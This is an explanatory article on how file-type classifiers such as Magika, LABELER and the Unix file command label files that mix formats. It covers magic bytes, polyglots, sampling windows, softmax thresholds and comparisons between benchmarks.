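# How content classifiers handle files that mix formats or embed other content

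## What is a content classifier, and what counts as a mixed file?

A content classifier is a program that reads all or part of a file or message and assigns it one or more labels based on its contents. The labels may be kinds of disallowed material, as in systems that screen social-media posts. They may also be formats and languages, such as PDF, PNG, HTML or Python, in which case the program is called a file-type classifier. Email services, browsers, code editors and virus scanners all depend on file-type classifiers.

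Most content classifiers assign each file a single type, but many files contain more than one type of content. Any such file is a mixed file, however its content is arranged. Examples include web pages with scripts, Word documents with pictures, and installation instructions with commands to paste into a terminal.

### Why software has to guess

Disks and networks handle a file as a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and nothing in the sequence reliably indicates how to read it. Three conventions partly solve this problem.

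The extension is the end of the file's name, such as .pdf or .py. Anyone can change it by renaming the file, and text pasted into an editor has none. The MIME type is a label such as text/html or image/png that is sent with the file, for instance in a web server's Content-Type header. WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, the standard for how browsers work out a file's type themselves, exists because many servers send a header that does not match the content. Some older Apache web servers, for example, have a bug that makes them label unrecognised files as plain text. The standard does not let browsers fall back on the extension for files fetched over the web, because extensions are "unreliable and easily spoofed".

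Magic bytes are fixed values at or near the start of a file. A GIF image starts with the characters GIF87a or GIF89a, and a PNG image starts with eight fixed bytes that include the letters PNG. Magic bytes are harder to lose because they are part of the content, but some are weak evidence of the format. The signature for a BMP image is only the two letters BM. Windows programs start with MZ, and *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ordinary text file could too. Most source code and prose files have no magic bytes.

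Even correct magic bytes don't show that the rest of the file matches them. *Content-Types Matter More Than You Think* (2018), a post on the browser blog text/plain, describes how attackers exploited this. Sites that accepted picture uploads began to reject any file that lacked the opening bytes of a JPEG, GIF or PNG. Attackers then put HTML and script into the metadata fields of real images, which passed the check. Browsers at the time searched a file's bytes for anything they could render as a page, so they treated these images as web pages and ran the script.

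Other software then acts on the label, so a wrong one can do harm. An editor uses it to pick a syntax highlighter, and a mail service uses it to decide whether to block an attachment. Google uses Magika, its open-source file-type classifier, to send files from Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing to the appropriate security and policy scanners, and the project page says it handles hundreds of billions of files a week. Specialised scanners are too resource-intensive to run on every file, so the Word scanner may never check a Word document that has the wrong label. According to Fratantonio and colleagues, Magika sends Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files a day that earlier detection methods would not have sent to them.

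### Signatures and learned classifiers

The older way to guess a file's type is with signatures, rules that recognise a format by fixed bytes or text patterns. The standard example is the Unix command file, which dates back to at least 1973. Programmers can also use its rules through a library named libmagic. Arch Linux's *FILE(1)*, the command's manual page, describes three groups of tests that run in order. Filesystem tests catch empty files and special files such as symbolic links. Magic tests look for known bytes at known positions. Language tests search the first few blocks of a text file for telltale strings, such as the keyword struct, which suggests C. According to the manual, the language tests are less reliable than the others. By default, the command stops at the first test that succeeds and prints the type it found, but an option makes it continue and list further matches.

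Most comparisons include two other signature tools, TrID and ExifTool. TrID gets its patterns from sample files. A companion program scans several files of one type and extracts the bytes that recur, and the library now covers 22,591 types. ExifTool is designed to read metadata, such as the camera settings in a photograph, and identifies the file's format in the process.

Learned classifiers replace the rules with a model trained on labelled examples. Guesslang, which Visual Studio Code uses to detect the language of pasted code, is a neural network trained on 1.9 million source files from public GitHub projects. It distinguishes 54 languages, and its developers report 93.45% accuracy on 230,000 test files. Magika covers binary formats as well as text, and classifies a file from three short samples of its content. It distinguished 113 types in the version described in the 2024 paper and now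 distinguishes more than 200.

Fratantonio and colleagues ran all five tools on 1.2 million files. The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over the types each tool supports. An F1 score runs from 0 to 100%, and both false reports and misses lower it.

| Tool | Method | Types supported, of 113 | Binary formats | Text formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| file (MIME output) | signatures | 91 | 96% | 68% |
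| ExifTool | signatures | 52 | 93% | 70% |
| TrID | signatures extracted from samples | 91 | 93% | 68% |
| Guesslang | learned | 29 | none supported | 77% |
| Magika | learned | 113 | 100% | 99% |

Signatures work well on binary formats, whose designers chose fixed opening bytes, but poorly on text, which has no such bytes. For example, the file command labels a JavaScript snippet in the paper as plain ASCII text, but labels it as JavaScript once the spaces around an equals sign are removed. The command scores 1% on PowerShell scripts, compared with 91% for Guesslang.

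Magika's developers built this benchmark and split their training and test files at random from one collection, both of which favour their tool. The gap on text is probably too wide for this advantage to explain fully. The benchmark has a more serious limit for mixed files, because every test file has exactly one correct label. The developers acknowledge that some files have several valid types and leave measuring accuracy on them to future work.

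### The kinds of mixed file

Most mixed files can be described as a host and an embedded part. The host is the content that gives the file its outer format, and the embedded part is content of another type placed inside the host.

Prose with code is the most common kind of mixed file in software work. A README, the introductory page of a software project, usually has explanations in Markdown (a light notation for headings and links) with commands between the paragraphs. A web page with scripts is similar, except that HTML has a defined place for JavaScript and the browser runs the code there, whereas the commands in a README don't run until a person copies them.

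A compound file belongs to a format designed to hold other types of file. If you rename a Word document from .docx to .zip, any unzipping program will open it and show the text in XML files and the pictures as separate images. The format list in Harvey's *ExifTool* marks many familiar formats as ZIP-based, including e-books and OpenDocument files.

An email with a photograph attached is text that contains encoded binary data. Email was designed for text, so the mail program converts the picture to base64, which turns every three bytes into four printable characters. The result contains the whole photograph but looks like a long run of random characters. The bytes FF D8 FF at the start of a JPEG become /9j/, so a signature based on the original bytes doesn't match.

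A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats at once, so different programs can read it differently. Some polyglots are harmless. For example, the designers of DICOM, the standard format for medical images, deliberately allowed a file to be a valid TIFF image as well, so that either kind of viewer can open it. Attackers, however, use polyglots to pass one format off as another. The terms "host" and "embedded part" don't fit polyglots well, because each program treats its own format as the outer one.

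Two formats can share a file when one is appended to the other, nested inside it or interleaved with it. Such files aren't necessarily malicious. Harvey's list of what ExifTool can find in JPEG photographs includes embedded video and preview images written after the official end of the picture. Some Samsung, Google and OnePlus phones also add their own data after that point.

An ambiguous file can look like a mixed one, but it holds a single piece of content that fits several names. Almost any valid C program is also valid C++, as Guesslang's documentation notes, and print("Hello world") is correct in Python, Ruby, Lua and several other languages. A classifier may also list both a specific format and the more general one it is built on, so a ranked list of candidates is not an inventory of the file's contents. Pontello's *TrID* shows the tool's output for a Word document in the older .doc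 format as 70.7% Microsoft Word and 29.3% generic OLE2 compound file, the container that .doc files use. These percentages are shares of matching points (58,000 for the Word pattern and 24,000 for the generic one), and both names apply to the whole file. VirusTotal's *trid*, a documentation page from the malware-scanning service, gives an example with five candidates, all ZIP-based formats, ranging from iOS application at 39.6% to ZIP archive at 7.9%.

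### Three possible true labels

To judge whether a classifier is wrong about a mixed file, we first have to define the correct label. There are three reasonable choices: the host type alone, the set of all types present, or a list of labelled spans, each with a start, an end and a type. We can derive the set from the list of spans, but not the reverse. The host type is by far the easiest to collect, because the file's extension usually indicates it.

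A README of 5,000 bytes might contain 3,000 bytes of prose and 2,000 bytes of shell commands. For a website that displays the file, the correct label is "Markdown". It would still be correct if the commands grew to 70% of the file, so the label doesn't depend on the proportions here. "Markdown" is also the correct label for a mail filter that blocks shell scripts, because opening the file doesn't run the commands, and a filter that reacted to the shell content would block harmless documentation.

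A scanner that looks for malicious instructions needs the full set of formats in a file, such as Markdown and shell, because one line that downloads and runs a stranger's program matters even if it is only 1% of the file. A tool that extracts commands to test whether they still work, or a translator who wants to leave the code alone, needs the spans, meaning where each format starts and ends. GitHub's *C# or Java?* (2019) reports that the company's language detector, Linguist, was 84% accurate on whole files but much less accurate without file extensions. It was also unsuitable for the snippets inside READMEs, because a snippet has no file name of its own.

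A list of every format found in a file is useful to a scanner, but it is the wrong basis for choosing how to open the file. In a 2014 message to a web-standards mailing list, Zalewski argued that a plain-text or CSV file can legitimately match a signature for HTML. For example, a tutorial saved as plain text might quote a whole web page. "Text and HTML" accurately describes its contents, but a browser that rendered the HTML because of that label would recreate the vulnerability that the image uploads exposed.

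### Precision, recall, F1 and macro-average

The standard measures count errors separately for each type. For shell scripts, say, a true positive (TP) is a shell script that the classifier reports as one, a false positive (FP) is some other file that it reports as a shell script, and a false negative (FN) is a shell script that it reports as something else. Precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier reports:

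$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test has 90 Markdown files and 10 shell scripts. The classifier labels 88 of the Markdown files correctly and the other 2 as shell. It labels 6 of the scripts correctly and the other 4 as Markdown.

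| Type | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 88 | 4 | 2 | 95.7% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Shell | 6 | 2 | 4 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

Plain accuracy is 94 files out of 100. The macro-average is the mean of the per-type scores, here (96.7 + 66.7) / 2, or 81.7%. It is lower than plain accuracy because the ten scripts count as much as the ninety Markdown files, which makes it useful when the rare type is the one that matters.

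Precision also depends on how common each type is. If the same classifier were run on 900 Markdown files and the same 10 scripts, it would make about 20 false reports of shell instead of 2. Precision for shell would fall from 75% to 23%, while recall stayed at 60%. Fratantonio and colleagues tested on roughly equal numbers of every type and suggest that users reweight the per-type results to match their own traffic. Reweighting works for recall but is not enough for precision, and therefore F1, because the number of false positives changes with the mix of files.

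The paper's headline figure of 99% is a macro-average over 113 types, so one weak type barely affects it. Excluding the catch-all labels for generic text and unknown data, the lowest per-type scores printed in the paper are 92% for Markdown and 94% for HTML. These are also the two text formats most likely to contain other content. The paper does not break down the errors, so mixed content is only a possible cause of the lower scores.

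These numbers depend on the choice of true label. Suppose a classifier labels the 5,000-byte README "Markdown". This is fully correct when scored against the host type. When scored against the set of types, the classifier has found one of two with no false reports, so precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%. When scored byte by byte against labelled spans, it is correct for about 60% of the file.

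## What does a classifier trained with one label per file do with a mixed one?

The classifier usually reports only one of the types in a mixed file. For a familiar mixture, such as a web page with scripts, it normally reports the host type. If no type scores clearly above the others, it may return a generic label such as "text". Magika is the best system to study for this because its developers have described its data, layers and decision rules in detail. Their paper came out as a preprint in 2024 and at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in 2025.

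### One label per file, but not one type

Fratantonio and colleagues collected 26.5 million files from GitHub and VirusTotal. The GitHub files were mostly source code, configuration files and documentation, and the VirusTotal files were programs, archives and office documents. The team started with 128 file extensions and merged equivalent ones, such as .jpg and .jpeg, which left 113 types, 70 of them binary and 43 text. They used about 24 million files for training, 1.2 million to tune the settings and another 1.2 million to test the result.

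Each file's label came from its extension, and the developers used a few simple rules to catch wrong labels. Every file had to be at least 16 bytes long. Binary files needed the right magic bytes, text files could contain only text characters, and files from VirusTotal had to be free of antivirus warnings. The developers didn't check the labels with existing file-type classifiers because that would have copied those tools' mistakes into the data.

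None of these rules rejects a file because it contains a second type of content, so a model trained on these files with one label each has still seen mixed ones. A web page full of JavaScript passes as HTML, and a README with shell commands passes as Markdown. In *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026) describe training LABELER, a classifier for text formats only, on files from public GitHub projects. They found that the .txt files included code and configuration, such as instructions with commands for the build tool CMake. They think this explains why LABELER and Magika both scored lowest on that type.

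Magika's training data therefore includes many mixed files, but its developers did not choose or count the mixtures. Web pages with scripts are common enough for the model to learn to label them HTML. The data may contain few or no examples of rarer combinations.

The test files come from the same collection as the training files, so they contain the same kinds of mixture. Magika's average F1 score on them is 99%, but a mixed file counts as fully correct if the answer matches its extension. When Fratantonio and colleagues divided the test files into ten random groups, average accuracy was 99.19%, plus or minus 0.03 points. The choice of test files from this collection therefore hardly affects the result, but the score doesn't measure how accuracy changes with the mixture.

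According to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), the current release recognizes more than 200 types, and its training data takes up over 3 terabytes uncompressed. Some types had too few real samples, so the developers used Gemini, Google's language model, to translate existing code and other structured files from one format to another. According to the project page from Fratantonio and colleagues, the whole dataset contains about 100 million files, and average precision and recall are about 99%. The new release still gives each file a single label.

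### From bytes to scores

The published model first strips whitespace from both ends of a file. It then reads three windows of 512 bytes each, at the start, centre and end. Because it reads a fixed amount, a huge file takes about as long to classify as a small one. Each byte enters the model as a number from 0 to 255, and 256 fills any gaps if the file is too short.

The model processes these 1,536 numbers in five steps:

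1. An embedding layer converts each number into a vector of 128 values that the model learned in training.
2. The model joins the vectors in groups of four, which gives 384 chunks with 512 values each.
3. Two dense layers, which compute weighted combinations of their inputs, reduce each chunk to 256 values. Each value measures how strongly the chunk matches some learned pattern.
4. Max pooling keeps the highest value that each of the 256 patterns reaches in any chunk, and discards the rest.
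5. A final layer turns the 256 remaining values into one score for each of the 113 types.

Max pooling keeps only the highest value each pattern reaches in any chunk, so the final layer has no direct measure of how much of a mixed file is in each format. For example, if a pattern that responds to JavaScript reaches 6 in one chunk and stays near 0 in the other 383, its pooled value is 6, the same as if it had reached 6 in 200 chunks.

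### The windows can miss the embedded part

Magika's output depends only on the bytes in its windows, so an embedded part outside them has no effect. To work out how often that would happen, suppose a file of 100,000 bytes has an embedded part of 4,000 bytes, which is equally likely to start at any position where it fits. The part can start anywhere from byte 0 to byte 96,000, which gives 96,001 positions.

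The first window covers bytes 0 to 511, and the part overlaps it if it starts at any of those 512 bytes. The last window covers bytes 99,488 to 99,999. To reach it, the part must start between bytes 95,489 and 96,000, which is another 512 positions. The centre window covers bytes 49,744 to 50,255. The part can overlap this one from either side, so it can start anywhere from byte 45,745 to byte 50,255, which is 4,511 positions. Altogether:

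$$\frac{512 + 4{,}511 + 512}{96{,}001} = \frac{5{,}535}{96{,}001} \approx 5.8\%$$

For the other 94.2% of positions, Magika reads nothing of the embedded part. More generally, for a file of $N$ bytes, a part of $m$ bytes and three windows of $w$ bytes, the share of positions with an overlap is

$$\frac{m + 3w - 1}{N - m + 1}$$

provided that the part is too short to reach two windows at once.

Newer versions have dropped the centre window. The source code in Google's *magika 1.1.0* defines only beginning and end windows. The documentation for an Elixir port of Fratantonio and colleagues' newer model gives their size as 1,024 bytes each. So the newer model reads 2,048 bytes instead of the published model's 1,536, but none from the middle of a large file. The table shows how often each model would read at least one byte of the embedded part in a 100,000-byte file.

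| Size of embedded part | Published model: three windows of 512 bytes | Newer model: two windows of 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 bytes | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 4,000 bytes | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| 40,000 bytes | 69.2% | 3.4% |

The difference is largest in the last row. Even when the embedded part makes up 40% of the file, the newer model reads none of it in about 97% of positions.

The parts of a real file aren't arranged at random. For instance, the data that some phones add after the end of a JPEG falls in the last window. The models are also less likely to miss part of a small file. If a 5,000-byte README contains one 500-byte block of commands, either model would read some of the block in about 45% of its possible positions. The published model reads files of up to 1,536 bytes in full.

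Missing the embedded part does no harm to a program that needs only the host type, and may help, since the classifier then gets no input that conflicts with the host. It is a serious problem for a scanner that needs every type in the file, because improving the later layers cannot recover bytes the model never reads.

Other single-label classifiers read different amounts of a file. LABELER takes the first and last 4 KB, which would overlap the 4,000-byte part in at most 8.5% of positions. The true figure may be lower, because LABELER keeps only the first 512 words and symbols from each end. According to Nandan and colleagues, Guesslang uses the entire file, so it avoids missing the part, but it still assigns only one type.

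### One type has to win

The scores from Magika's final layer, known as logits, can be any positive or negative numbers. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit for type $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum runs over all the types, so the probabilities always add up to 1. One type can gain probability only if others lose it.

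Imagine that Magika reads a file with both HTML and JavaScript in its windows, and that each gets a logit of 5 while the other 111 types get 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4 and $e^0$ is 1, each of the two true types gets

$$\frac{148.4}{148.4 + 148.4 + 111} \approx 0.36$$

The alternative is to apply a separate function, the sigmoid, to each logit:

$$\sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

A logit of 5 then gives a score of 0.993 whatever the other logits are, so HTML and JavaScript can both score 0.993 in the same file.

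We couldn't just replace softmax with sigmoids in a trained model, though. A sigmoid turns a logit of 0 into 0.5, so the 111 absent types would each get a probability of 50%. The model has to be trained with sigmoids to learn clearly negative logits for absent types, such as −5, which gives a probability of 0.007.

Softmax can divide the probability unevenly, because it turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The next table shows some examples, again with logits of 0 for the other 111 types.

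| Logits for HTML and JavaScript | Softmax probabilities | Sigmoid probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.993 and 0.993 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 and 0.50 | over 0.999 each |
| 10 and 8 | 0.88 and 0.12 | over 0.999 each |
| 10 and 7 | 0.95 and 0.05 | over 0.999 each |

In the last row, the model has strong evidence for both types, but softmax gives HTML 95% and JavaScript 5%. Anyone looking at those numbers would think the file was almost certainly plain HTML. So a high probability from a single-label classifier doesn't show that a file contains only one format.

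The training method also favours a single label. Magika was trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, which for each file is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the file's label. Suppose a web page with scripts is labelled HTML. If the model gives HTML and JavaScript 0.5 each, the loss is 0.69. If it gives HTML 0.99, the loss is 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probability of JavaScript towards zero on such pages, even though they contain JavaScript.

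Some mixtures appear in the training data under more than one label. If 60% of similar files are labelled PHP and 40% HTML, the model minimises its average loss by outputting 0.6 for PHP and 0.4 for HTML. These scores reflect how often similar files had each label, not the share of bytes in each format.

### How a threshold produces a generic label

Magika reports a type only if its probability exceeds that type's threshold. For each type, Fratantonio and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest recall among those that met 99% precision on the tuning files. They found that a threshold of 0.80 worked well for HTML but poorly for PDF. The published model reports the most probable type among those that exceed their thresholds. If none do, it returns TXT when its best guess is a text format and UNKNOWN when it is a binary one.

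In the example with two logits of 5, HTML gets 0.36, far below its threshold of 0.80. If the threshold for JavaScript is also above 0.36, neither type qualifies and Magika returns TXT. The user sees only "generic text document", even though the model detected good evidence of two specific formats. This is an error by the developers' definition, under which TXT is correct only if no more specific text type applies.

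TXT is also not a reliable sign that a file is mixed. Magika's developers trained it to use the two generic labels by adding strings of random characters to the TXT samples and using random bytes for UNKNOWN. Magika also returns generic labels for some files under about 100 bytes because its confidence scores are low. A user who sees TXT can't tell whether the file is an unusual mixture, a short note or a format that Magika wasn't trained to identify.

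Users can relax the thresholds. *Magika Concepts*, a page of the tool's documentation, describes high-confidence, medium-confidence and best-guess modes. Best-guess mode always returns the most probable type, so if HTML and JavaScript are nearly tied, a tiny difference decides the answer. The tool's detailed output also includes the model's raw prediction and its score, which would show that a TXT result was originally a low-scoring prediction of HTML. It doesn't list the second most probable type, so the JavaScript would still be missing.

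LABELER uses a threshold of 0.5 for every type and returns "unknown" below it. Two equally probable types can't both exceed 0.5, so an exact tie always produces "unknown". In the experiments by Nandan and colleagues, LABELER returned "unknown" for only 0.8% of the test files, for any reason. The test files came from GitHub, where mixtures are common, so LABELER evidently assigns a specific type to most mixed files.

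### A classifier with both kinds of output

*pico-type* (Kishore, 2026) describes a small classifier that combines softmax and sigmoids. It has seven output layers, which share the rest of the network. Six each give a single answer, such as the general category, the programming language or the MIME type. The seventh detects six kinds of sensitive content, including passwords, email addresses and access keys. It uses a separate sigmoid for each kind and flags those whose output reaches 0.5, so a settings file with a password and an email address can get both flags.

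The same classifier also has to choose between "code" and "text". It identifies a programming language only if it has chosen "code", and a human language only if it has chosen "text", so a tutorial with English explanations and Python examples can be labelled English or Python, but not both.

The seventh layer got a perfect score, but only on artificial samples, which are weak evidence of how it would perform on real files. An earlier version of pico-type identified human languages with 94.3% accuracy on artificial text but only 19.0% on Wikipedia articles.

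Sigmoid outputs also need training labels that list every type in a file. If a web page containing JavaScript were labelled only as HTML, training would push the JavaScript output toward zero for that page. A file extension gives only one type, so a multi-label classifier needs another source for the other labels.

### Some files have no single correct label

Better windows and a different output layer would not help if the file has no single correct label. Some languages are designed to be mixed in one file. *Static Code Analysis of Multilanguage Software Systems* (2019) argues that a program that analyses such files must detect the mixture and read each piece by the rules of its own language. It gives the example of JSP, a web page format that can combine Java, JavaScript, HTML and special JSP tags. PHP files can similarly contain HTML, JavaScript and PHP.

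A PHP file may consist almost entirely of HTML, with one line of PHP to insert the date. Its extension is still .php, because the web server has to run that line. If a classifier labels the file HTML, the label fits most of the content but counts as an error in a test that uses extensions as the correct labels.

Researchers noticed the problem before Magika. *Machine Learning Based Source Code Classification Using Syntax Oriented Features* (2017) reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 147,843 source files in 29 languages. It suggests that the remaining errors come mainly from short files that are equally plausible in several languages, such as header files for C, C++ and Objective-C, and from pairs of languages that can each be embedded in the other. The classifier performed fairly well when embedding goes only one way, as with SQL queries inside another language.

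The paper presents these reasons as speculation, but the distinction makes sense. If SQL often appears in Python files and Python never appears in SQL files, a file with both is always Python, and a model can learn that rule. But when either language can contain the other, finding both doesn't show which is the host.

Merging similar types removes some of the ambiguity. LABELER has one label for C and C++, one for Java and Groovy, and one for JavaScript and TypeScript. Magika's 2025 release instead separates C from C++, JavaScript from TypeScript, and ordinary JSON from JSONL, which puts one JSON record on each line. Finer labels are useful to a code editor, but they also mean that more files have several correct labels. For example, a file with a single JSON record on one line is valid as both JSON and JSONL. Merging wouldn't help with a web page that contains scripts, because a single label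 for HTML and JavaScript would be of little use to anyone who needs to tell them apart.

### No graded test so far

Fratantonio and colleagues consider one label enough for the vast majority of files, though they don't count how many files are exceptions. For files with several types, they suggest users could examine the few most probable types instead of only the most probable one, but they leave testing this to future work.

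Without further training, the second most probable type may not be a reliable guide to what else a file contains, because it may be a similar format that isn't there, such as C++ for a C program. Training also lowers the probability of embedded types in the most familiar mixtures, as the loss calculation shows. The developers warn that someone could deliberately alter a file to make Magika mislabel it, which is a different problem from ordinary mixed content.

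A controlled test would combine a host and an embedded part of known types, increase the embedded part in steps from nothing to nearly the whole file, and record the label at each step. No such test has turned up in later papers on file-type classifiers. Nandan and colleagues compare LABELER with Magika on ordinary files with one label each. *MimeLens* (Bommarito, 2026) presents a classifier trained on pieces from random positions in files, which makes it less dependent on the opening bytes. The paper's experiments with network packets and disk blocks vary which bytes the classifier receives, but not the proportions of different content. It is therefore unknown how much JavaScript a web page would need before Magika's label changed from HTML, or whether Magika would return TXT in between.

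## How much accuracy is lost on files that mix text, markup and code?

Without a graded test, the evidence is indirect. We can compare a classifier's scores on types that often contain other content, such as HTML, with its scores on types that rarely do. When the test files come from the same collection as the training files, LABELER and Magika both score 94% on HTML, only four or five points below their averages. On files from a different collection, Magika's HTML score drops to 63%. Mixing may cause part of that drop, but the comparison has other problems that could account for much of it.

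### The LABELER study

The 63% comes from Nandan and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike. They built LABELER to recognise 54 text formats on ordinary users' computers, where it has to run in the background with little processing power. Their files came from The Stack, a public collection of openly licensed code already sorted by type. For six languages with too few files there, including COBOL and MATLAB, they used its larger successor, The Stack v2. They used 80% of the roughly 9.75 million files for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

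Magika works on raw bytes, whereas LABELER uses a tokenizer to split the text into words and symbols. The tokenizer also breaks words at internal capitals and converts them to lower case, so camelPart becomes "camel" and "part", while == stays whole. The 4,096 most common tokens each get a number, and all others count as unknown. The network then detects patterns in runs of four tokens at each end of the file, combines the results and picks one type with softmax.

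Nandan and colleagues compared LABELER with version 1.0.1 of Magika's library on about 970,000 test files. LABELER's macro-average F1 score was 98.0%, against 90.6% for Magika. LABELER took 1.05 milliseconds per file, compared with 3.85 for Magika, and scored higher on every type that both tools support. The table shows some of the types, with Magika's scores from its developers' own 2024 test where they reported them.

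| Type | Often contains other languages? | LABELER, The Stack | Magika, The Stack | Magika, own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (.txt) | yes | 79% | 31% | 84% |
| HTML | yes | 94% | 63% | 94% |
| ASP | yes | 99% | 49% | 99% |
| Objective-C++ | yes | 96% | 76% | – |
| PHP | yes | 98% | 94% | – |
| Fortran | rarely | 98% | 85% | – |
| Pascal | rarely | 100% | 86% | – |
| CSV | rarely | 94% | 84% | 99% |

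ASP files are web pages with code that runs on the server, and Objective-C++ files can combine Objective-C and C++. The first four types in the table account for about 40% of the gap between LABELER's average and Magika's. Without them, LABELER would average about 99% and Magika about 94%.

### Does mixing explain the gap?

Nandan and colleagues attribute the low scores on .txt files to mixed content such as CMake commands. They mention "a few" such files but don't count them. Their published scores allow a rough check.

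If CMake commands led Magika to label many .txt files as CMake, its score for the CMake type would suffer, because each of those files would be a false positive. The F1 formula can be rearranged to give the total number of errors for a type:

$$FP + FN = 2\,TP\left(\frac{1}{F_1} - 1\right)$$

The test had 16,316 CMake files, so Magika can't have correctly identified more than that. Its F1 score for CMake was 97.1%, which implies at most about 975 errors, counting both false positives and false negatives. Even if all of them involved .txt files, that would be only 4.5% of the 21,540 .txt files in the test.

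The same calculation gives upper limits of about 2,900 files for shell, 2,500 for YAML and 1,500 for Python. At most 37% of the .txt files could have been labeled as one of these three types or CMake, and the true share is probably much lower. Some .txt files may instead have received labels that LABELER doesn't have, such as Markdown, which would not affect the scores for the other types.

A score of 31% for text could also result from Magika labelling files of other types as text. Magika returns its generic text label whenever it isn't confident about a text format, so unfamiliar Perl or LaTeX files could lower the score even if they contained no other format. If Magika never gave the text label to a file of another type, the score would mean that it recognised only 19% of the .txt files. But if it recognised 60% of them, it must also have labelled about 48,000 other files as text, or 5%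 of the rest of the test.

The file command had a similar result in the benchmark by Fratantonio and colleagues. It labels unrecognised code as plain text, and it scored only 17% on the text type.

The results on unmixed types are further evidence that mixed content does not fully explain why Magika trails LABELER. The gap is 10 to 14 points on Fortran, Pascal and CSV, which rarely contain other languages, but only 4 points on PHP, which often contains HTML and JavaScript.

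### How the comparison favours LABELER

LABELER and Magika were both trained on similar content from GitHub, but only LABELER was trained on The Stack and learned how it assigns types. If a page contains server code and The Stack labels it ASP, Magika is marked wrong for labeling it HTML, even if its developers would have used that label.

Nandan and colleagues retrained LABELER with no more than 2,000 files per type, and its recall was still higher than Magika's, although its precision was lower. They credit the tokenizer and the design of the network. A model may also learn more about The Stack's labels from 2,000 of its files than from a far larger collection from elsewhere. Telling these explanations apart would require training both networks on the same files.

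The two tools also have different lists of types, so Nandan and colleagues mapped Magika's answers to LABELER's labels. For instance, they counted "Groovy" as correct for LABELER's combined Java and Groovy type. This works when one label falls entirely within another, which is often not the case for templates and server pages.

Magika's F1 score of 63% for HTML could be largely due to JSP files, a type it doesn't support. The test included 19,837 JSP files and 20,179 HTML files. A JSP file often looks like a web page with some Java in it, so HTML may be the closest label Magika has. If it labelled every file of both types as HTML, its recall for HTML would be perfect, but its precision would be 50% and its F1 score would be 67%, close to its actual score.

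We can't tell whether this happened, because Magika may have labelled many JSP files as Java or plain text, and Nandan and colleagues don't state whether they counted files of unsupported types as false positives. If they did, mixed files would explain much of the low HTML score, but the remedy would be a JSP label. Magika could still score 63% even if it recognised ordinary web pages with scripts very well.

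### HTML and Markdown on Magika's own test

In Magika's own test, which avoids the mapping problem and the change of collection, the published model's scores for HTML (94%) and Markdown (92%) were five and seven points below its average for text formats. Those gaps equal the loss from mixed content only if nothing else contributed to them.

LABELER's HTML score on The Stack is about four points below its average, which suggests a similar loss. But its CSV score is just as low, and CSV files are mostly plain tables. Short files, unusual files and wrong labels in the data can also lower a score by a few points, so four to seven points is better read as a rough upper limit on the loss from common mixtures than as a measurement.

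These figures are also a poor measure of accuracy on mixtures that are rare in the training data. An HTML report containing a long SQL query might be much harder to label than a web page with a script, but the HTML score would barely change if such reports made up only one in a thousand files.

LABELER has no label for Markdown, so the large comparison leaves out README files in Markdown, which are probably the most common files that mix prose and code.

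### Templates and notebooks

A template is a file with gaps that a program fills in to produce another file. A template for a web page might be mostly HTML, with a few commands that insert a customer's name or repeat a table row. A template has an output type as well as a host type and an embedded language, and the same template language can produce HTML, emails, settings files or Markdown.

Magika has separate labels for at least two template languages, Jinja and Handlebars, which both appear in the examples on its PyPI page. Developers often save Jinja templates with the extension .html. If Magika labels such a file "Jinja template", the label is more informative than "HTML", but it counts as an error in a test that takes its labels from file extensions.

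In August 2025, users of the Crystal programming language's forum complained that code-hosting sites count every .ecr file, Crystal's template format, as HTML. As a result, projects written purely in Crystal appear to contain HTML even when their templates only produce settings files. The sites treat Ruby's .erb templates the same way, but not Jinja or Liquid templates. One user suggested naming files by both types, such as some_page.ecr.html or README.ecr.md. That would work for new projects, but it wouldn't help a classifier that reads only the contents.

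Jupyter notebooks are easier to handle because they are JSON files that store explanations, code and results separately. Google gave notebooks their own label in the 2025 release of Magika, and that label is enough to choose the right program to open the file. A scanner that needs the code can then read the JSON, which marks each cell as Markdown or code, so it doesn't need a classifier to find the boundaries.

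The notebook label doesn't name the programming language, and some cells contain commands in a second language. A tool that has to identify every language must still look inside the cells. None of the scores above measure how well a classifier does that, because neither LABELER nor the 2024 version of Magika has a notebook label.

### Classifying snippets and spans

We could avoid the mixture by extracting each piece of code and classifying it separately, but a snippet provides much less evidence than a whole file.

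According to GitHub, Linguist first checks the file's name and extension, settings that some editors store in the file, and the opening line that tells Unix which program should run a script. It then applies hand-written rules to the content and, if they fail, uses a simple statistical model trained on a small sample. A snippet from a README has no name and usually no such opening line, so Linguist would have to rely on the rules and the model, which are its weakest methods. Accuracy therefore falls on snippets because these clues are missing, even when the snippet contains only one language.

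Linguist doesn't label the code inside a README. In GitHub's *Is it possible to detect language used in README.md?*, a user asks how to make Linguist recognise a project whose only file is a README with PHP and SQL. According to the reply, Linguist supports only one language per file, so it treats the project as all Markdown. It also leaves Markdown out of a project's language statistics by default. The suggested workarounds are to override that setting or move the code into separate files.

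A span classifier would have to locate each piece of content and identify its type. Where the format marks the boundaries, ordinary parsing can do most of this. HTML puts scripts between tags, and Markdown can enclose code between rows of backticks, often with the language's name at the top. The task is harder in plain-text files, emails and chat messages, where a command may follow a sentence with nothing to separate them.

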